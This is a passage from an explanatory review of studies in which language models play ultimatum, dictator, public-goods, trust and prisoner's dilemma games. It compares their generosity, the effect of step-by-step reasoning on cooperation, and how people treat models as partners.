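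Only Gemini 1.5 Pro offered a smaller share each time the stakes rose. The other models' offers either hardly changed or moved up and down, sometimes by a lot. Opus offered 37 per cent of 200 rupees but 8 per cent of 2,000, while GPT-3.5 offered 9 per cent of 20 rupees and 39 per cent of 200.

Fear of refusal can't explain changes in the dictator game, because the recipient can't refuse, but several models' gifts were just as erratic. In every session, Sonnet 4.5 gave exactly half of 20, 200 and 200,000 rupees, but exactly a fifth of 2,000 rupees. Concern for the other player seems unlikely to explain the smaller share at 2,000 rupees. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more consistent, giving between 43 and 50 per cent at every stake. DeepSeek-R1 consistently gave almost nothing.

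Polachek and colleagues also varied how much money the model was told it had before the game. Nine of the ten models offered less when told they already had 493 rupees, with GPT-4 and Kimi K1.5 offering about 15 percentage points less. Prior wealth had made no significant difference to people's offers. If anything, a richer player can better afford to be generous, so this result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the models' offers express a stable concern for others.

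### Human and AI opponents

*How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* (Araujo and Uhlig, 2026), a University of Chicago working paper, tested the effect of stakes without advising the proposer to make a low offer. It gave six models between 10 and 10,000 dollars to divide in the ultimatum game. The other player was either a person or another AI model, and in half of the prompts the model advised a human proposer instead of playing for itself. Five of the six models were small enough to run on a laptop, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest systems.

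| Model | Average offer, % of the sum | Change for each tenfold rise in the sum, points | Change when the responder is human, points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5 | no clear change | +6.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2 | +5.7 | −23.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 32B | 33.1 | −5.1 | +27.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1 | −9.3 | no clear change |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3 | −5.5 | +6.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9 | −13.2 | +12.9 |

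Four of the models, all except Gemma, offered a smaller share when there was more to divide, as people do, and offered more to a person than to another model. Human investors in the trust game also send less to a simulated partner than to a human one.

Araujo and Uhlig sort the choices into three patterns. In "Spock mode", named after the logical character in *Star Trek*, the model keeps nearly everything. In "human mode" it makes fair offers like those people make, and in "altruistic mode" it gives away considerably more than half. The same model can switch modes when the conditions change. Llama 3.3 offered more than nine tenths of the sum when it played for itself against another model, but far less when it advised a person.

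Neither fairness nor ordinary caution can justify giving away nine tenths of the money. The models' written reasons are mostly about the risk that the offer will be refused. In one case, Mistral recommended keeping $1 and giving $9 to the other model because this would make acceptance more likely. In the abstract of a later version of the paper, Araujo and Uhlig conclude that the apparently altruistic offers reflect this concern about acceptance. If so, the largest offers are poor evidence for the first view, although they also warn that a model's stated reason may not be what produced its offer.

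They suspect that this comes from training models to be helpful and polite, but their experiment does not test that explanation. GPT-5 mini, which they list among the models trained to follow instructions, was the least generous of the six.

Some of the extreme offers may also be mistakes. The prompt said that the model had 10 dollars "to distribute", and the answer had to list amounts labelled "keep" and "distribute". A weak model might enter the full 10 dollars under "distribute" as the amount available, not the amount given away. Araujo and Uhlig discarded answers in which the two amounts did not add up to the total, but this check would miss such a mistake because 0 and 10 add up correctly. They argue that the models' written reasons rule out error, which is convincing for Mistral's example, where the text makes clear who gets what. Rerunning the experiment with clearer labels would be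 worthwhile.

### What an over-generous offer costs

A proposer's average earnings from 100 dollars are

(100 − offer) × share of responders who accept.

Fewer than a fifth of the student responders in Mei and colleagues' data would accept 1 dollar, so a proposer who offered that would earn less than 20 dollars on average. About 92 per cent would accept an even split, which would earn the proposer 46 dollars on average. Llama 3.2 offered 68 dollars on average, which would leave the proposer only 32 dollars even if every responder accepted, 14 less than from an even split.

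With these students, offering more than 54 dollars cannot earn the proposer more than an even split would, because the proposer would keep less than 46 dollars even if nobody refused. Fear of refusal is therefore a good reason to offer about half, but not two thirds.

Araujo and Uhlig used a simpler rule to estimate what the models lost. They assumed that people accept any offer of at least 25 per cent and refuse anything lower, so a proposer can earn at most 75 dollars out of 100. The forgone share is then

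(75 − actual earnings) ÷ 75.

A proposer who offers 68 dollars misses out on 57 per cent of the possible earnings, and one who offers an even split misses out on 33 per cent. An offer of 20 dollars earns the proposer nothing, because the responder refuses it. Among models playing for themselves against a person, the average share of possible earnings lost ranged from 60 per cent for GPT-5 mini to 97 per cent for Llama 3.3. The paper gives no such estimate for the DeepSeek model.

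Some of these losses came mainly from offering people too little. GPT-5 mini offered them only about 18 per cent, and Gemma, which forwent 80 per cent, offered only about 11 per cent of the smallest sum, so both lost money mainly because the assumed responder refused. *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* (2026), a research brief from the university's Becker Friedman Institute, attributes the losses to models giving away more than they need to. That explanation fits the two Llama models and Mistral, but not most of the losses of GPT-5 mini and Gemma.

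### When the dictator can also take

People give less in dictator games when they can also take money from the recipient, which is surprising if they give only out of concern for the other player. Suppose a dictator with 10 dollars prefers giving 2 dollars to giving nothing. If the rules also let the dictator take 5 dollars, giving 2 is still possible, so a dictator who prefers that to taking 5 should still give 2.

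A common explanation is that people judge a choice against the alternatives. Giving nothing is the meanest option when people can only give, so some give a little to avoid it, but the same choice looks decent when they could also take the other person's money. Players who can only give may also infer from the setup that the researcher expects a gift.

Shenkman, Parshakov and Matkin of HSE University in Perm tested ten models from the United States, China and Russia on both versions. Their article, *Comparative analysis of large language models and human behavior in the Dictator Game*, appeared in the Journal of the New Economic Association in 2026. According to Rambler, a Russian news site, the models gave 41 to 68 per cent more than people when they could only give. If the people gave the usual human average, that would be roughly 40 to 50 per cent of the sum. When the rules allowed taking,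 the models took money 29 per cent less often than people, and took smaller amounts when they did.

The models took something 29 per cent less often than people did, but still fairly often. If half of the human players took something, for instance, the models would have done so in about 36 per cent of sessions. Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok and Llama came closest to human behaviour, while Qwen and a model that Rambler calls GPT-4-mini were the most generous.

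Models may take less than people do out of concern for the recipient, or because they tend to choose the middle of the range. If a dictator can give or take up to 5 dollars, the midpoint is to do neither. Comparing each model's gifts with and without the option to take would help to separate these explanations. A player with a fixed concern for the recipient should give the same amount in both versions, while one that always chose the midpoint would give nothing once taking was allowed. Rambler's figures only compare the models with people, so both explanations remain possible. Parshakov prefers to say that the behaviour looks altruistic, because he holds that models have no preferences or motives of their own.

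The same group's second study shows how much the choice of human baseline matters. In *Гендерные различия в игре диктатора* ("Gender differences in the dictator game"), Parshakov, Paklina and colleagues (2026) gave five newer models, including GPT-5 and Grok-4, male or female profiles and 10 dollars to divide. The models gave an average of 3.57 dollars with male profiles and 4.18 with female ones. In the comparison experiment, from 1998, men gave 0.82 dollars and women 1.60. The models seem three or four times as generous by that standard, but those participants gave unusually little. The models gave only 8 to 14 percentage points more than the 28 per cent average across dictator experiments. Grok was among the most generous models in this study and Qwen among the least, although Qwen was one of the most generous in the group's other study.

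### Predicting what people give

A model asked to play a person may give its prediction of what a person would do, and that prediction may overestimate how generous people are. Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol (2025), in *A publicly available benchmark for assessing large language models' ability to predict*, collected the instructions and results of 106 dictator-game experiments from 12 countries, then asked four chatbots to predict the results from the instructions. GPT-4 and GPT-4o correctly identified three kinds of player (self-interested, inequality-averse and fully altruistic), but they consistently underestimated selfishness and overestimated altruism. Bard and Bing failed to identify even the general pattern.

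All of Polachek and colleagues' prompts told the models to respond as if they were human, so a model that overestimates people's generosity could make a high offer just by following that instruction. This bias cannot fully explain GPT-4's equal splits when it played as an assistant in Mei and colleagues' study, because GPT-4 predicts that some people are selfish but never played selfishly itself.

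The first view therefore holds best in the ordinary dictator game, where most models give more than people do. It holds much less well when the conditions change. When the instructions recommended keeping the money, five of Polachek and colleagues' ten models gave less on average than the 28 per cent that people usually give. Only GPT-4 and GPT-4o, both since superseded, gave more than that at every stake. Under the same advice in the ultimatum game, most models offered less than the 40 per cent that people usually offer. When the Chicago models offered more than half, the reason given in their output was mostly the risk of refusal.

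The second view, that generosity depends on the model, explains these results better, but generosity also depends on the game. Claude Opus 4.5 cooperated in 70 per cent of rounds in Affonso's study but gave away only 3 per cent of the money as dictator in Polachek and colleagues' study, if the identifier in their appendix is right.

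## Whether step-by-step reasoning makes models less cooperative

Some of the generosity in the early studies may have come from models that answered before working out which choice paid best. In a one-shot public-goods game, a player always earns more by contributing nothing. A reasoning model, which is trained to work through a problem in text before answering, should find that choice more reliably. If this explains the generosity, models will become more selfish than GPT-4 as their reasoning improves. Supporters of the first view would expect otherwise, because GPT-4 could already find the best choice in the bomb risk game and still gave away half its money in the dictator game.

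### Adding reasoning to one-shot games

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) first had GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, play a one-shot public-goods game in a group of four. Each player had 100 points and could contribute all or none of them. As in the earlier four-player example, every player received half of the pot. The prompt gave no goal and described everything else, "such as preferable strategies, trust level, and future interaction", as uncertain.

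When GPT-4o answered directly, it contributed in 96 of 100 trials. Li and Shirado then made it write a fixed number of reasoning steps before choosing, and asked again whenever it wrote the wrong number of steps. Its contribution rate fell by about 60 per cent with five or six steps and was 33 per cent with 15, so most of the drop came from the first few steps. In another version, GPT-4o reread its first answer before giving a final one, which lowered the rate by 57.7 per cent, to roughly 40 per cent.

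In one published example, GPT-4o reasoned in five steps. It clarified the objective, considered what would follow from contributing and then from not contributing, compared the outcomes, and ended by allowing for uncertainty and "maximizing self-interest", although the prompt contained no instruction to maximise anything.

Li and Shirado next compared five pairs of models, with 100 trials per game. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player could keep 100 points or give them to the partner, who received double. In two punishment games, the model could give up 6 points to remove 30 from someone who had either failed to return the model's gift (second-party punishment) or taken points from a bystander (third-party punishment).

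| Without → with reasoning | Dictator: share given, % | Prisoner's dilemma: cooperated, % | Public goods: contributed, % | Second-party: punished, % | Third-party: punished, % |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o → o1 | 50 → 42 | 95 → 16 | 96 → 20 | 13 → 4 | 98 → 59 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 47 → 30 | 96 → 3 | 100 → 2 | 100 → 74 | 100 → 81 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 49 → 28 | 3 → 0 | 23 → 0 | 90 → 79 | 95 → 100 |
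| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off → on | 41 → 32 | 100 → 96 | 99 → 93 | 92 → 74 | 97 → 100 |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking off → on | 50 → 10 | 100 → 0 | 64 → 0 | 96 → 57 | 100 → 59 |

In all five pairs, the reasoning version cooperated less in all three cooperation games, but the size of the effect varied greatly. The Claude and Qwen pairs are the best evidence because each compares one model with its thinking switched off and on, whereas GPT-4o and o1 may differ in other ways too. In the prisoner's dilemma, thinking ended Qwen's cooperation but barely changed Claude's.

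The order of the options may have exaggerated some of the gaps. Option A was always the cooperative or punishing choice, and Gemini 2.0 Flash without reasoning chose it in 396 of 400 trials. The model may have tended to cooperate and punish, or it may have favoured the first option until it reasoned. Li and Shirado acknowledge that future work should randomise the order. Option order can't explain all the results, since GPT-4o usually turned down Option A in second-party punishment, and reasoning also lowered giving in the dictator game, which had no lettered options.

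The results for punishment are more mixed than the abstract suggests. Reasoning reduced second-party punishment in every pair, but DeepSeek-R1 and Claude with thinking punished slightly more than their non-reasoning counterparts in the third-party game. R1 never cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma or the public-goods game, yet it gave up points to punish a stranger's theft in all 100 trials and gave away more than a quarter of its points as dictator. A player who only wanted points would do neither unless it expected some later reward, and that expectation would also have been a reason to cooperate.

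Li and Shirado had GPT-4o and o1 play ten rounds in groups of four, with 100 groups for each possible mix of the two models. Each contribution added 100 points to a group's total, so a group could gain at most 4,000. Groups of four GPT-4o players earned 3,932 points, apparently measured as this gain, and groups of four o1 players earned 740. Each additional o1 player lowered the total.

In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o at first because it contributed less often but still shared in the pot. Over time, o1 contributed slightly more. GPT-4o contributed less, especially when it had several o1 partners, so the advantage of free riding shrank. In groups with two of each model, the contribution rate fell from 57.5 per cent to below 50.

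### Groups that can punish free riders

People often keep contributing to public goods if they can punish those who don't. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave language models the same opportunity, using a design that Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach used with people in 2006. Seven copies of one model played 15 rounds. At the start of each round, every copy chose between a group with sanctions and a group without them, then decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute to its group's pot. Each pot was multiplied by 1.6 and shared equally among the group's members. In the group with sanctions, a member could then spend one token to add one token to another member's total or remove three from it.

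Each player earned 52 tokens per round if everyone contributed everything and 40 if nobody contributed. In the table, free riding means contributing 5 tokens or fewer.

| Model | Average contribution, of 20 | Free riding, % of choices | Earnings per round | Pattern over time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0 | 46.8 | Increasingly cooperative |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 0 | 41.4 | Increasingly cooperative |
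| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0 | 45.7 | Increasingly cooperative |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0 | 48.1 | Increasingly cooperative |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 29.5 | 37.0 | Unstable |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0 | 41.5 | No change |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7.2 | 43.7 | No change |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51.4 | 43.5 | Unstable |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69.3 | 39.8 | Increasingly defecting |

The four models that contributed the most were not reasoning models. Llama matched the people in the original experiment, who contributed 18.3 tokens, but by different means. People punished more often than they rewarded, while every model did the reverse.

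Only o1-mini clearly became a free rider, though the paper's subtitle describes reasoning models in general that way. At low and medium effort, o3-mini kept contributing about half its tokens whatever happened. The contributions of o1-preview and of o3-mini at high effort swung up and down, and the researchers could afford only one run of each.

By contrast, o3-mini contributed more as OpenAI's setting for reasoning effort went up, with average contributions rising from 9.3 to 11.1 to 12.6 tokens across the three settings. Earnings fell, however, and at high effort they were below the 40 tokens that players would have earned if nobody had contributed. Only punishment could have caused that, because it destroys tokens, while rewards move them from one player to another. This is weak evidence because there was only one run at high effort, but it doesn't fit the idea that more reasoning means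 more free riding.

All the reasoning models in this experiment came from OpenAI, so the results cannot separate the effect of reasoning from that of the developer's other training. The models without reasoning training also wrote down reasons before they chose, and the prompt for choosing a group told them to "reason deeply". GPT-4o wrote out its reasons for 15 rounds and never free rode, although a few written steps had stopped most of its contributions in Li and Shirado's one-shot game. Writing out reasons is therefore not enough to make a model selfish. Models also have better reasons to contribute in a repeated game with rewards and punishments.

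Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify the models' written reasons. The increasingly cooperative models mentioned fostering cooperation in 91.5 per cent of their contribution decisions, compared with 28.1 per cent for o1-mini. But they also mentioned maximising their own payoff in 84.5 per cent. In one example, Llama contributed all 20 tokens to "maximize the project's earnings and, by extension, my own payoff". In a group of seven, each contributed token returns only about 0.23 tokens (1.6 ÷ 7) to the player who gave it. Llama also hoped to influence how the others rewarded and punished, which is a more sensible reason, but some of this cooperation may still have come from miscalculating the payoff rather than from goodwill.

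The researchers changed the payoffs and the wording to see whether the pattern held. In every version, Llama contributed most of its tokens and o1-mini contributed much less. When the prompt described the game as a community project, o1-mini's free riding fell from 69 to 46 per cent of choices. That is a large drop for a model that is supposed to have worked out its answer from the payoffs, though the researchers treat it as minor. The result comes from a single run.

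### The hypothesis about people

Li and Shirado took the main title of their paper from a 2012 article by Rand, Greene and Nowak, who argued that people are generous on impulse and become selfish when they reflect. In the experiment behind this idea, people in a four-person public-goods game contributed more when they had to decide quickly than when they had to wait. Li and Shirado propose that language models behave similarly. In an earlier version of their paper, they report that o1 took 26 seconds to answer on average, while GPT-4o took less than two.

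Large replications have given little support to the finding that people cooperate more under time pressure. The *Registered replication report* (2017) combined 21 new runs of the experiment, using a protocol that Rand had vetted. The original analysis left out anyone who missed the time limit or answered too soon, and found a 15.3 percentage point gap in cooperation. The same method gave a gap of 10.4 points in the replications. But when the researchers included everyone, time pressure had little or no effect on cooperation (Medical Xpress, 2017).

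Excluding participants can by itself create a gap in contributions if quick deciders are more generous to begin with, and some evidence suggests they are. *Spontaneous cooperation for prosocials, but not for proselfs* found that people who took longer to decide contributed less. On one estimate, contributions fell by 19 per cent as decision times rose from about 3 to 32 seconds.

Suppose half of people decide quickly and give 60 per cent, the other half decide slowly and give 50 per cent, and time pressure changes nothing. A researcher who drops the slow people from the hurried group and the quick people from the delayed group will still find a gap of ten percentage points. The *Registered replication report* concludes that the results are consistent with this kind of selection and with no causal effect of time pressure.

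Other experiments have had mixed results. Verkoeijen and Bouwmeester (2014), in *Does Intuition Cause Cooperation?*, found that time pressure had no effect on cooperation. Cone and Rand (2014), in *Time Pressure Increases Cooperation in Competitively Framed Social Dilemmas*, found that it increased cooperation when the instructions presented the game as a competition, but not with the usual wording. Capraro and Cococcioni (2016), in *Rethinking spontaneous giving*, put 837 people under either extreme time pressure or a forced delay, and those under time pressure were more selfish.

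*Is intuition really cooperative?* provides the best support for the hypothesis. The study was designed to avoid the problem of missed time limits, and it found that hurried people cooperated more. The paper describes this result as the first independent evidence for the hypothesis. It counts 12 earlier studies by groups unconnected with the original team, none of which found a positive effect.

The hypothesis about people is therefore unproven, but the experiments with models don't depend on it. The two are only loosely comparable, because a deadline limits how long a person can think about a choice they already understand, while a prompt for reasoning steps changes the text the model bases its answer on.

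### When reasoning supports cooperation

Careful reasoning should sometimes lead even a selfish player to cooperate. Suppose that two cooperators earn 2 points each, two defectors earn 1 each, and a lone defector earns 3 while the partner gets nothing. After every round there is an 80 per cent chance of another, so a game lasts five rounds on average. The partner plays grim trigger, which means it cooperates until the player defects and then defects in every later round. Always cooperating earns an average of 2 × 5 = 10 points. Always defecting earns 3 points in the first round and 1 per round for an average of four more rounds, or 7 points in total.

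*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on this game and three other social dilemmas, telling each model to maximise its own points. In one-shot games, the five newer models defected almost every time. Gemini 3 Flash did so whether it reasoned first or answered immediately. GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time, except in the public-goods game, where it usually free rode.

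In one-shot games the models achieved 7 per cent of the possible gain from full cooperation, compared with 59 per cent in repeated games. Gemini 3 Flash did about equally well with and without reasoning. When Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which the models that earned more became more common, the share of the gain achieved rose from 59 to 99 per cent. The models' written reasons were mostly about their own earnings, so they were cooperating to earn more.

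A model can respond sensibly to repetition without calculating any of this. Teo found that Qwen 2.5 models, which are not reasoning models, contributed more to public goods when the game had no fixed end, in line with the theory. But their contributions did not change as the end approached, so Teo suspects that they recognised a type of game and produced the behaviour that usually goes with it.

*Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata and colleagues, Nature Human Behaviour, 2025) found that skill in one kind of game did not carry over to another. GPT-4 earned a lot in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but after a single defection by its partner, it defected for the rest of the game. GPT-4 predates reasoning models, so such harsh play doesn't require reasoning training. It did badly in the battle of the sexes, where two players want to choose the same option but each prefers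 a different one, and it failed to find the obvious solution of taking turns. A little reasoning about the partner can help both players, since GPT-4 coordinated better when it was asked to predict the other player's move before choosing its own.

Some recent models write out their reasoning and still cooperate. In Affonso's study, Claude Opus 4.6 often cooperated even in the last round, whereas GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Nano, which are reasoning models, rarely cooperated. These results, like those for Claude 3.7 and Qwen3, suggest that we can't predict a model's choices just from knowing that it reasons.

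### Three explanations

One-shot games are easy enough that a modern model doesn't need step-by-step reasoning to find the choice that earns it the most. In *CoopEval*, Gemini 3 Flash found the selfish choice without any reasoning once the prompt told it to maximise its own points. This counts against the simplest explanation for why reasoning so often reduces cooperation in these games, which is that reasoning helps a model find the selfish choice, while a model that answers immediately cooperates by mistake. DeepSeek-R1's gifts and costly punishments don't fit this explanation either.

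Training may also be responsible. Developers train reasoning models largely on problems with one right answer, such as those in mathematics, so the models may treat a game as one more problem to solve. Li and Shirado make a similar suggestion, noting that many benchmarks resemble contests or exams in which success means outperforming others. This could explain why o1-mini free rode less when the game looked more like a community project and less like a textbook exercise. But training cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o became less cooperative when a prompt merely asked it for reasoning steps, and Qwen3-30B, which can reason, always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma when its thinking was off.

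The remaining explanation is that Li and Shirado's prompts did not specify whether the model should aim to increase its own points or the group's. A model that answers immediately doesn't have to settle this, but one that writes out a comparison of the options needs some standard for judging them. In the published example, GPT-4o used self-interest, perhaps because most writing about these games assumes it. This explanation is also consistent with Claude 3.7's behavior, since its reasoning may have used a different standard.

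One experiment could tell the three apart. Researchers would take versions of an open model from before and after its training on reasoning problems, and have each version play with and without reasoning. The prompt would either give no goal, ask the model to get the most points for itself, or ask it to get the most points for the group. The researchers would randomize the order of the options.

- If reasoning finds the selfish choice, a model told to earn as much as it can should still cooperate fairly often when it answers at once, and stop when it reasons.
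- If the training is responsible, the trained version should cooperate less than the untrained one even when both answer at once and neither has a goal.
- If the missing goal is responsible, reasoning should reduce cooperation only when the prompt gives no goal.

*CoopEval* covers part of this design. It gave every model a selfish goal, tested Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, and found no gap in cooperation between the two, as the third explanation predicts. However, it did not run the same games with no goal or with a goal for the group. Gemini 3 Flash might have defected even without being told to maximise its points, in which case the instruction made no difference. The missing goal is the best explanation so far, but the evidence for it comes from different models playing under different rules.

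## Trust games, and games between models and real people

In most of the experiments so far, a language model played against a program, a copy of itself or a partner who existed only in the prompt. Experiments with real partners are more complicated, because people decide how to treat a model partly by what they believe about it. In the trust game, each player's choice depends heavily on what they believe about the other.

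### What a trustee's return is worth

Suppose an investor with 10 dollars sends 6 to a trustee. The experimenter triples this to 18, and the investor ends up with 4 dollars plus whatever the trustee returns.

| Trustee returns | Investor ends with | Trustee ends with |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 4 | 18 |
| 6 (one third) | 10 | 12 |
| 9 (half) | 13 | 9 |
| 12 (two thirds) | 16 | 6 |

Sending the money creates 12 new dollars. If the trustee returns one third, the investor breaks even and the trustee keeps all 12. The average human trustee keeps nearly all of them. When Mei and colleagues tested GPT-4, it usually returned two thirds, which splits the gain equally.

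### Trust, generosity and taste for risk

In *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) used variants of the trust game to separate an investor's trust from generosity and willingness to take risks. (This is not the group that compared five developers' chatbots.) They tested GPT-4, several older OpenAI models and some small open ones, all long since replaced. Each model took the roles of 53 invented characters, with names, ages and jobs, and wrote out its beliefs, desires and intentions before choosing.

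To isolate generosity, researchers removed the trustee's option to return anything. The amount sent was still tripled, but the investor knew that none of it would come back. In an earlier experiment with people, investors sent 6.0 dollars out of 10 in the ordinary game and 3.6 in this version. GPT-4 sent 6.9 and 6.3. About nine tenths of what GPT-4 sent in the ordinary game can therefore be attributed to generosity, compared with six tenths for people.

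Xie and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 anticipates reciprocity as people do. The direction of the effect supports this conclusion, but the effect is only borderline significant (p = 0.05) and a quarter of the size seen in people. The smaller Llama 2 13B did not show the effect.

For risk, they used a game in which the investor either keeps things safe, so that both players get 10 dollars, or trusts the other player. If the trustee honours that trust, both get 15. If not, the investor gets 8 and the trustee 22. The prompt gave the probability *p* that the trustee would honour it. An investor who cared only about average earnings would trust whenever

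15*p* + 8(1 − *p*) > 10,

which means whenever *p* is above 2/7, or about 29 per cent. GPT-4 trusted more often as *p* rose, much as people do, while Vicuna 13B, a small open model, barely responded to the odds.

In the last comparison, the same 46 per cent chance of success depended on either a gamble or another person's decision. People took the chance more often when it depended on a person (54 per cent, against 29 per cent for the gamble). GPT-4 did too, but the gap was twice as wide (72 against 21 per cent). Xie and colleagues describe GPT-4's match with people as high. That is fair about the direction of its choices, but GPT-4 would not accurately predict how much people trust one another.

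### Chatbots as trustees

Xie and colleagues always assigned the model a character. *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (Ou, Eikmans and colleagues, 2025) also tested models without one. It used the web versions of ChatGPT-4, Claude and Google's Bard between November 2023 and January 2024. Both players started with 12 points, and the investor could send 0, 4, 8 or 12, which the experimenters tripled. The human data came from 82 women who had taken part in an earlier study of testosterone.

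In the one-shot game, people and all three chatbots sent about half their points as investors. As trustees, the chatbots returned 23 to 32 per cent of their points, and the human players, who were women, returned 17 per cent. These figures look low because they count the trustee's own 12 points as well as the tripled sum. If the investor sends 6 points, roughly the average, the trustee holds 12 + 18 = 30. A human trustee would then return 5.1 points, Claude 6.9 and ChatGPT-4 9.6. As shares of the tripled sum, that is 28 per cent for people, 38 for Claude and 53 for ChatGPT-4. The investor would lose slightly with a human trustee and gain with any of the chatbots.

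The chatbots' advantage did not consistently hold in a six-round game with the same partner. In the first round, people doubled their return to 34 per cent of their points. ChatGPT-4 returned 51 per cent, but Claude and Bard returned 17 to 21 per cent.

People also responded strongly to how their partner had treated them. When a trustee returned 10 percentage points more, the human investor sent about 14 points more in the next round. ChatGPT-4 hardly reacted, and Claude sent about 2 points less. Ou and colleagues conclude that the chatbots' reasoning about the other player was unstable. Their procedure may partly explain this result, since each request had the chatbot play both sides of five complete games. A model that generates a whole batch of games at once may not respond to the trustee's last return as a person waiting for it would.

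Telling the chatbot to be selfish or unselfish changed its choices 2 to 2.5 times as much as switching to another chatbot did. When told to be selfish, Claude returned nothing as the trustee.

The gaps between models are much wider in Affonso's newer set of 25 models. Scores on his trust index range from 0.03 for GPT-5 Nano to 0.66 for Claude Opus 4.5. His paper lists the index separately from the amounts sent and returned, so 0.66 does not mean that Opus sent 66 per cent of its money. The range fits the second view, that behaviour depends on the model. GPT-5 Nano also cooperated least.

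### When ChatGPT decides for the other player

*Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025) tested how people respond to a model, which none of the results above show. In an online experiment, 2,905 people played five games for real money. In each interaction, one of the two players had ChatGPT's support, and ChatGPT could make the decision for them. That player still received the earnings, so anyone who cheated ChatGPT was taking money from a person. The researchers had collected ChatGPT's choices in advance, using the version of 30 January 2023.

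Most participants made each decision twice, once in case a person had decided for the other side and once in case ChatGPT had:

| Decision | A person decides | ChatGPT decides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trust game: invested | 74% | 62% |
| Trust game: returned, out of 6 | 2.55 | 2.35 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperated | 56% | 49% |
| Stag hunt: cooperated | 76% | 70% |
| Coordination game: picked the most popular option | 69% | 60% |
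| Ultimatum game: offered, out of 10 | 4.81 | 4.53 |
| Ultimatum game: lowest offer accepted | 4.12 | 4.17 |

In the stag hunt, both players do best if both cooperate, but a player who cooperates alone does badly. In the coordination game, two players earn more if they name the same planet.

All seven differences are statistically significant, and most are small. In this trust game, the investor could send 2 units of money, which became 6, so the investor again broke even if the trustee returned one third. Trustees returned more than that, giving the investor an average profit of 0.55 units when a person had chosen to invest and 0.35 when ChatGPT had. The 0.2-unit difference in the return therefore reduced the investor's profit by more than a third.

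The participants' wariness was only sometimes justified. As a trustee, this version of ChatGPT returned little, so people who declined to invest in it had a point. (That is the opposite of what Mei and colleagues found with slightly later models, which is one more reason not to generalise from a single version.) In the prisoner's dilemma, however, ChatGPT always cooperated. Two cooperators earned 5 units each and two defectors 3 each, while a lone defector earned 8 and the partner 1. From the cooperation rates in the table, the average earnings are:

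| Pairing | Person deciding for themselves | Other side | Pair together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two people | 4.37 | 4.37 | 8.73 |
| A person and ChatGPT | 6.53 | 2.96 | 9.49 |

ChatGPT's cooperation raised the pair's total earnings, but the opponent gained more than the whole increase, so the person ChatGPT represented earned less than if both sides had defected. People's reluctance to cooperate with a machine explains only a little of this. If people had cooperated with ChatGPT as often as they did with one another, its client would have earned 3.24 units, still well below 4.37. The larger problem was that ChatGPT cooperated with everyone, including the many people who defected.

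Participants could not learn this, because they received no feedback between games. They rated ChatGPT as less trustworthy and less cooperative than people, and they cared less about equal outcomes when it made the decision, even though the same person received the money. Some participants had first answered seven questions about themselves, such as whether they preferred selfishness or altruism, so that ChatGPT could decide as they would, but this made no difference to how others treated it. Experience with ChatGPT didn't significantly reduce the gap either.

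Even so, people were willing to let ChatGPT play for them. They delegated 38 per cent of their decisions when the other player would know they had done so, and 41 per cent otherwise. They delegated more than half of their decisions about whether to invest.

### Exploiting a partner who will cooperate

People may defect against a machine because they expect it to defect, or because they expect it to cooperate and see no harm in taking advantage. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish these motives in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* by recording what people expected as well as what they chose. They compared 600 participants in Japan with 604 from an earlier study in the United States. The Japanese data date from 2021, before ChatGPT, and participants were told only that the agent was being developed to reason similarly to humans. The results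 therefore concern artificial agents in general, not language models.

Each person played either a prisoner's dilemma or a simplified trust game, once. In the trust game, the first player could end the game with 30 points for each player or leave the decision to the second. The second player could then choose 70 points each, or 100 for themselves and nothing for the first. The first player had already cooperated by then, so the second could not justify the selfish choice by fear of betrayal.

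Americans cooperated significantly less with artificial agents than with people. In the earlier study, they had expected both kinds of partner to cooperate about equally often, so low expectations of machines don't explain the gap. They also felt bad about exploiting a person but not about exploiting a machine. Karpus and colleagues call this pattern algorithm exploitation. They had predicted that it would appear in Japan too, but Japanese participants cooperated equally with both kinds of partner and felt much the same about exploiting either.

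The researchers suggest Japan's traditions of animism as one possible reason, but they also cite surveys in which people in Japan viewed robots less favourably than people in Western countries did. The experiment shows that exploiting machines is not a universal human response, but it compared two samples of online workers and did not identify why they differed.

The American result suggests that some people would exploit a model that always cooperates. Its reliability could win over people who defect only out of mistrust, but it would make defection more tempting to people who exploit partners they expect to cooperate.

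### Fair, selfish and cooperative agents

In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave people a chance to learn how a model behaves. The machine penalty is people's tendency to cooperate less with machines than with other people. The 1,152 participants, mostly university students in China, played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with a new partner each round. Partners exchanged free-form messages twice before choosing, then saw the result.

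Some participants played with other people, and the rest played with GPT-4, which the researchers had prompted to be one of three characters. The selfish agent maximised its own points. The cooperative agent tried to maximise the joint result. The fair agent balanced its own interest with the collective one, but put its own slightly first. The researchers did not tell any of the agents to cooperate, defect, or keep or break promises.

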